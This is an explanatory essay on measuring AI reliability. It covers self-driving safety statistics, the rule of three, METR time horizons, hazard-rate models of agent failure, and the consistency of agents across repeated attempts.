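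Waymo's results were better. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and tested models in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures kept falling as more computing power was used for training, roughly following a power law that levels off at a constant. A power law has the same general shape as Hutter's curve, with each further gain requiring a multiple of the resources needed for the last.

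These three studies are the best evidence here on how driving networks improve with scale, and they favour the view that generalisation makes each gain easier, though later gains are still harder than earlier ones. They don't show whether this holds for one-in-a-million events, which are too rare to affect their scores much. They also don't test systems that draw on general knowledge from language and images, which inspire much of the current hope. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026), by a vice president at the robotaxi company Motional, argues for combining such models with dedicated work on rare scenarios. Because existing benchmarks consisted mainly of ordinary driving, Waymo has released *WOD-E2E* (2025), test material containing 4,021 driving segments of situations with a frequency below 0.03%.

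### Simulating rare events

Developers can also make rare events common in simulation. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said at the CES 2026 technology show that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, as Tech Brew reported. That makes a simulator that produces mostly useful driving attractive. Liu and Feng's group at the University of Michigan trained simulated vehicles to behave dangerously around the car under test, which made testing thousands of times faster, according to Michigan Engineering (2023).

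In the frequency model, simulation makes chosen situations more frequent, which also strengthens the training signal from them. It works best on dangers that engineers can describe, such as a driver who cuts in too closely. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Generative AI has since weakened that objection, because it can produce scenes nobody wrote down. Koopman now expects it to help with some unusual combinations but thinks it probably won't be enough, since a model trained on recorded driving has its own gaps in rare situations. A simulated pedestrian who reacts unrealistically could also teach the car the wrong response.

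### Entering new cities

Waymo's recent expansion is the best real-world evidence for generalisation. If each city had a completely new set of rare situations, the fourteenth would take about as much driving experience as the first. In Phoenix, about a year passed between Waymo's first driverless rides for invited customers and the general opening in October 2020, although the pandemic interrupted the service. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported on 8 July 2026 that the company was about to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, Waymo began opening rides to the public in three of them, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo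 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Much of what the cars learned in earlier cities must therefore carry over. The speed of expansion doesn't show how much carries over, because money and permits also affect it, and Waymo chooses which streets to serve. Opening dates also don't show how often the cars fail after launch. For its planned launch in Germany, Waymo still planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

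## How much testing it takes to show high reliability

A system can be reliable enough for a job long before anyone can tell that it is. If a fix brings the failure rate down to the required level, nobody will know until the system has run long enough that a less reliable one would probably have failed. This testing adds to the delay from finding and fixing rare failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

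(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a success rate of 99% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, 99.9% takes about 3,000 and 99.99% takes about 30,000, so each extra nine takes ten times as much testing. If one failure is allowed, showing 99% takes about 473 trials.

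The rule, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate rather than a best guess, is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had never had a disaster with a procedure. After 100 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

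A system that only just meets the standard, with a true success rate of 99%, has only a 5% chance of passing the test by completing 300 trials without a failure. Even a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time will fail at least one trial in about a quarter of such tests. A developer therefore has to build a system much more reliable than the standard requires or run a longer test that allows some failures.

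How long it takes to show high reliability depends on the task. A chatbot can produce 30,000 replies overnight, but if a person needs two minutes to judge each one, checking them takes 1,000 hours. Driving is much slower to test because the failures that matter most are rare.

### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. (The 2025 rate of 1.10 gives 272 million.) A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

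Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because a car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their failure rate precisely, or to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
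|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take the fleet of 100 cars about 500 years, or 11 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the safer cars in about 99. Over a much shorter distance, luck could easily produce or hide a 20% difference. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

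These figures are correct, but the formula behind the last row is inaccurate for much safer cars, because its approximation works well only when there are at least 30 or so deaths. If the cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula would give 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that cars with no deaths would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, which is still a very long test. Proving a 20% improvement would take about 20 times as many miles, so developers can prove a large advantage far sooner than a small one.

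Several of the assumptions are debatable. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for system safety engineers, includes the objection that there is no reason to stop at 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair criticism of the RAND report's 400 years, but running a fleet that size is no longer testing before release. If customers own and supervise the cars, the results also reflect the combined performance of the person and the software.

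The 95% confidence level is a convention too. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would cut the failure-free distance to about 64 million miles. A regulator might reasonably accept less than 95%, since delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. But even at 50%, the 100 cars would need almost three years to drive the required distance.

Other assumptions make the test look easier than it is. The calculation treats the human death rate as fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. That rate also includes motorcyclists, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

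### Updates, gaps and faulty tests

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout testing, but developers keep changing their software. If the 100-car fleet received a new version every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Driving that far with no deaths would show only that the version's death rate was less than about 150 times the human rate.

Miles driven on earlier versions should still count for something, since most of the software carries over from one version to the next. But how much they should count is an engineering judgement that statistics can't settle. The same difficulty arises when a developer fixes a failure found in testing, because the fix probably makes the system safer but could also break something that worked before.

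A test without failures is also evidence only about situations like those it included. Suppose a system passes 30,000 trials, which puts its failure rate on that kind of case below 0.01%. If 1% of real use involves a situation the test left out, and the system always fails on it, the true failure rate could be just over 1%. Running more trials of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would running 100 small variations on each of 300 situations if the system tends to pass or fail all the variations of a situation together.

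Faulty test questions create the opposite problem by making a good system look unreliable. If 2% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a perfect system scores only 98%. Test makers can often ignore such errors when the best models score 60%, but when they want to measure reliability of 99.9% or 99.99%, the test may contain more errors than the system makes.

### Why METR does not publish a 99% time horizon

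The amount of testing needed also affects the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no figure for 99% because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on reliably. A few broken tasks could also change the result a lot.

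Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon study, estimated in a note published by METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. Otherwise, Kwa warned, scores could stall at 98% and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

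METR's published horizons come from a suite of over a hundred tasks of all lengths. Ten bands of task length with 300 tasks each would need 3,000 tasks. If one band contained eight-hour tasks, it would take 2,400 hours of skilled work for a person to complete each one once. METR runs its agents on each task six times, but repeats can't replace new tasks, because an agent often gets the same task right every time or wrong every time. The tasks also need upkeep. *METR Time Horizons* reported that METR removed flawed tasks when it updated the suite in early 2026.

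METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown in similar ways. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Kwa points out, the 50% and 80% figures are not fully independent. Both come from the same simple curve fitted to all the results. Different curves fit the existing data about equally well but diverge widely near 100% reliability. Gus Hamilton (2026), who reanalysed METR's data, estimated that telling two such curves apart at a failure rate of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

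### Counting less serious failures

Deaths are too rare to count before release, but testers can instead count a more common outcome, such as injuries. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles instead of 11 billion. Comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers therefore rely mainly on injuries and other serious crashes. In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules that expand crash reporting and require companies to report their mileage, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can use the crash and mileage reports to calculate a crash rate.

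But fewer injuries imply fewer deaths only if the mix of crashes stays roughly the same, and software makes different mistakes from people. A car might avoid thousands of minor bumps by braking promptly and still, once in 50 million miles, drive at full speed into something it failed to recognise. Its death rate could then be higher than a human driver's despite an excellent injury record.

The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain, because many drivers don't report small crashes. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated total of 382 when unreported crashes are included. A self-driving car with a rate of 250 would be worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. Injuries are underreported less, so injury counts are a better compromise between frequency and accuracy.

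Developers have also counted disengagements, times when a safety driver takes over from the software. The 98.2% from the 1995 minivan trip was a measure of this kind. From 2014, California required companies to report disengagements every year. Cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV.

Disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. A cautious driver takes over whenever a situation looks awkward, so careful testing makes the disengagement rate worse. A company can improve its rate by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A takeover also doesn't show whether the car would have crashed. Developers try to work that out afterwards, but the answer depends on their analysis.

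California has now dropped its count of disengagements. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report cases where a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Commenters had asked for this change partly to reduce the burden of reporting, but it also removes precautionary takeovers from the figures. The new figures should be more useful for finding faults, though they could leave out cases where a car makes a bad decision with all its equipment working.

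### Simulation and safety cases

Developers can also use simulation to estimate a crash rate. They simulate a situation thousands of times, see how often the car crashes, and multiply by how often the situation happens on the road. If another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles and the car crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins, developers would expect one such crash every 10 million miles. They add up the rates for all the situations to get an overall crash rate.

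This total is only as accurate as its inputs. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the developer thought, the number of crashes predicted from them should be three times as high. The total also leaves out crashes in any situation that nobody simulated. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 accept simulation as part of the evidence, but UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers also have to test on tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Real driving can reveal errors in the simulator, but it is least likely to reveal them for the rarest events.

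Regulators increasingly ask companies to combine all this evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* defines as "a structured argument that a particular system or technology is safe". A company might list the hazards in a city, explain how the car handles each one, and support each step with test results, simulations and engineering analysis. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests.

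California requires both test miles and a safety case. A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy ordinary-sized cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is less than about 32 times the rate of reported human crashes. The required miles can reveal that a car is obviously unready, but showing that it is safe takes other evidence.

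A good safety case can address some problems that mileage counts can't. After an update, engineers can identify which parts of the argument the new software affects and repeat the tests for those parts. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would require a safety case for each version of a driving system, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

The company seeking approval writes its own safety case, so a hazard that its engineers overlook will probably be missing from it. California accepts a description of how the evidence supports the case and does not require companies to submit all of the evidence. It also recognises that no single safety standard covers these systems. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that the federal bill would not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities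 Dive reported.

Even a thorough safety case can't confirm a death rate as low as a human driver's before release. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Regulators have moved in that direction. The UN rules require monitoring after deployment, and California's DMV can now restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, when public safety requires it.

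## How errors add up over long tasks

A system that is good at every step of a job can still be bad at the job. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is then

pⁿ

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task correctly about 90% of the time, a 69-step task about half the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To complete the 69-step task correctly 99% of the time, it could make only one mistake in about 6,900 steps.

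By the same formula, halving the failure rate per step doubles the number of steps a system can complete at any given success rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% increases the length of task it completes half the time from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.9% increases that length to 693. On a benchmark of single steps, those gains would look like diminishing returns, which is the illusion that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, is named after.

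### METR's time horizon

Real work doesn't come with a numbered list of steps, which is why METR measures tasks in skilled human time instead. To estimate an agent's time horizon, its researchers fit a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so β is about 1.

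A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

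METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, which would take a programmer more than three working days, so it may be less employable than the figure suggests.

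### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, never changes. (The minutes are those a person would need.) This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

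S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his curve predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR had estimated 0.25 times, and the difference was within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

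People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. The professionals in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, though he also noted that pooling strong and weak workers could produce the same pattern.

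### A hazard that changes

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s stretches or shrinks the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard one hour in.

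A curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but k was significantly below 1 for every model Hamilton tested. Within weeks, Ord conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher chance of success on very long tasks and a lower chance on short ones. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. Its chance of completing a 40-hour task is 6% with a constant hazard and 20% with k = 0.6. In both cases it fails half of its 10-hour tasks, but if the hazard is highest at the start, more of those failures come early. Short tasks are then riskier than Ord's first model implied, and they are the tasks on which anyone would look for 99% reliability.

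### From 50% to 99%

The table shows how long a task that same agent could take on at higher success rates.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 99% | 8.7 min | 31 s | 6.1 min |
| 99.9% | 52 s | 0.7 s | 36 s |

The columns roughly agree at 80% but are far apart at 99%, and the available data don't show which is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, and METR got a similar result in March 2026 when it tested several curves on groups of tasks it had left out of the fitting. Ord estimates that the curves as actually fitted differ about 20-fold at 99%. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible to begin with, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

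The same arithmetic gives the delay before the 99% horizon reaches 10 hours, where the 50% horizon already is. Under a constant hazard, the agent's horizons must grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. At k = 0.6, they must grow about 1,160-fold, which takes 10.2 doublings, or 37 months. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, the delays would have been about three and a half years and six years.

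The wait would be 6 to 10 months for a use that needs only 80% reliability. Beyond 99%, each additional nine takes 12 months under a constant hazard and 20 months at k = 0.6. This agrees with Karpathy's expectation that each nine takes equal work, if the industry as a whole does the same amount of work each year.

These delays assume that the doubling continues and that the curve keeps its shape. The second assumption has some support, because Ord notes that k has hardly changed as models have improved. Nearly all the progress has come from stretching the time scale.

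### How far to trust the curve

The 31-second figure is probably too pessimistic, because the same formula gives an implausible result for people. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, a professional's 99% horizon would be 0.06 seconds. METR mentions research in which people failed at one in 100 to one in 200 trivial tasks, and those tasks surely took longer than 0.06 seconds. The Weibull curve may describe people well on tasks that take an hour and still be useless for tasks that take a second. The same could be true of agents.

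METR's own curve has the opposite weakness. It predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail easy ones, and those few failures distort the whole fit. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR also tried a curve on which no agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time on any task, however short. An agent with that limit has no 99.9% horizon, and its developers could give it one only by removing the random failures, not by lengthening its 50% horizon.

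Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Two of the 99% horizons in the table, 8.7 and 6.1 minutes, fall within this range. If the finding is right, an agent that reached 99% on two-minute tasks would also be close to 99% on half-hour tasks, and a small improvement could raise its 99% horizon from two minutes to thirty.

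They also warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will rise steadily beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. It could level off again or rise steeply.

### How far to trust the trend

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but this can't be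 tested without more data from METR.

This is mostly reassuring for the delay calculation. The delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the 99% horizon reaching it depends on the ratio between the two horizons and on the doubling time, so an error that scales both horizons equally cancels out. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the 22-month delay by about two months, while the choice of curve changes it by fifteen months.

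Past robustness does little to guarantee that the trend will continue, though. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data. They fit equally well but gave very different forecasts. The doubling time has already dropped from seven months to 3.6 and could change again. A forecaster who assumed in 2025 that it would stay the same would have underestimated progress.

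METR's trend describes self-contained tasks with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam had to derive the METR-style estimates from a different index of AI capability, and critics have suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take another 18 months if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, and Naam thinks they are growing more slowly.

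### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The curve doesn't show that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, although Ord and Hamilton interpret k below 1 that way. If it did, anyone supervising an agent could safely relax after the start.

Ord had noted the problem in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. In the pooled results, the success rate is 74% on one-hour tasks, 42% on ten-hour tasks and 35% on twenty-hour tasks. The pooled hazard therefore falls from 26% in the first hour to under 2% an hour between the tenth and the twentieth. It falls because agents almost never succeed at hard tasks of ten hours or more, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, where the hazard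 was low from the start.

Zhao proved the point made in this footnote. A fitted Weibull k is only a lower limit on the k within tasks, so an estimate of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, and METR could not determine which by collecting more data of this kind. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty. The Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading agents.

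Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a ten-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a twenty-hour task. In general, the single task has to be 2^(1/k) times as long. Zhao estimated this factor from METR's current data at about 1.6 for the median model, and a factor below two implies that the hazard rises during a task. However, this result depends on which tasks are included. A rising hazard was clear for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on. No model showed a clearly falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

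Even this assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao doubts. So Ord conceded too much. Hamilton's curve may well describe how success falls as tasks get longer, which is enough for the delay calculation, but it is not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

### Errors that spread

The pⁿ formula assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it appears. Zhao tested this with chains of simple sums, in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted each of 100 chains eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. The first 24 steps were identical in both tasks, but the model got them right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) and only 573 of 800 long runs (72%).

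If steps were independent and the error rate stayed constant within each chain, a model that completes 24 steps 87% of the time should complete 48 steps at least 76% of the time. Zhao's figures imply that the model did so in at most 22% of runs, so pⁿ greatly overestimated its success rate here.

A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger effect when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. For both models, the biggest single cause seemed to be that longer tasks came with longer lists of numbers to search, although doubling the lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen's instructions. Both are small models working on an artificial task, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about the leading agents. But the results do show that making a task longer can make its early steps harder.

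A model's earlier mistakes can also make its later steps less reliable. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan that a task required, so the models only had to carry it out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarizes the results: among models that answer without reasoning first, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. A Qwen3 model that did reason first stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so this problem may matter less than it did, but Zhao's models also reasoned and still did worse on longer tasks.

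### Errors that agents repair

The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because most mistakes don't ruin a task. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually sees the test fail and fixes it. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% without any repair would have the same effect. In its original study, METR attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

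Repair carries its own risks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, which increases n. If every operation carried a 1% risk of irreparable damage, those extra operations would reduce the chance of success from 82% to 45%. Agents can also damage work that was fine. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking a model to reconsider its answer sometimes spoils a correct one. Repair works best when something outside the model, such as a failed test, shows that there is a mistake.

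Many steps in a long task can't do lasting damage. In the main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything in the outside world. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Counting all 98 actions would badly overstate the number of chances for harm. If the agent had asked for confirmation before those two, it would have needed a few seconds of a person's attention.

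Splitting the work is another way to stop errors from adding up. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 10-hour half-life completes a one-hour task 93% of the time and a ten-hour task 50% of the time. If the ten-hour task consists of ten one-hour parts, and a perfect check after each part lets the agent retry a failed part once, the agent would finish the whole task about 96% of the time.

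That calculation makes two assumptions that often don't hold. The first is that the work divides cleanly. METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't, and its typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The second assumption is that a retry's chance of success doesn't depend on the first attempt having failed, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

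## Why one success does not guarantee the next

Whether a retry helps depends on how an agent's failures are spread across its tasks. A steady agent might always solve the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while an erratic agent might have an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. A benchmark that runs every task once would score both at about 80%.

A tester can tell the two agents apart only by repeating the tasks. Pass^k is the chance that a system succeeds on all of k separate tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. The steady agent's pass^8 is 80%, while the erratic agent's is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Every other agent with an 80% average has a pass^8 between these two values. Developers often instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, which reverses the ranking. The steady agent's pass@8 is 80% and the erratic agent's is 99.9997%.

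Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. In it, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. Two customers with the same request should get the same answer, so repeated success matters more in customer service than occasional success.

Real agents are steady on some tasks and erratic on others. Among METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved a third and sometimes solved a third. If it succeeded half the time on the last third, its average would be 50% and its pass^8 (the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts) would be about 33%. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 0.4%. "Always" here means six runs out of six, which is a weak test, because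 an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

### Fencing in the failures

The steady agent is much easier to deploy. Its owner can find the tasks it fails, send those to people, and limit the agent to the rest, which it never fails. Limiting the erratic agent in this way doesn't help, because whichever fifth of its tasks the owner takes away, it still fails on 20% of what remains.

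This works only if someone can recognise the bad tasks in advance. A rule such as "no refunds on tickets bought with two cards" would be enough, but a failure can be perfectly repeatable without following any rule that anyone can see. Kelly and colleagues found many such failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it failed on only one of them 61% to 85% of the time and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Anyone who had tested only those three would have expected the model to answer the fourth correctly.

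Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents can flag their own likely failures by asking them to rate their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The confidence test was part of a larger comparison of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months up to mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data. They scored four things:

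- For consistency, they took the share p of an agent's runs that succeeded on a task and calculated (2p − 1)². This is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. They averaged it with scores for how similar the agent's actions and its use of resources were from run to run.
- For robustness, they divided accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- For predictability, they compared the agent's stated confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)².
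- For safety, they multiplied the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, as judged by an AI model, and subtracted the result from 1.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three scores. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Their main finding is that accuracy rose quickly while reliability improved only a little. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. Across the 15 agents, average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table shows τ-bench results for three of the models, taken from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and, for GPT-5.5, *Agent*.

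| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
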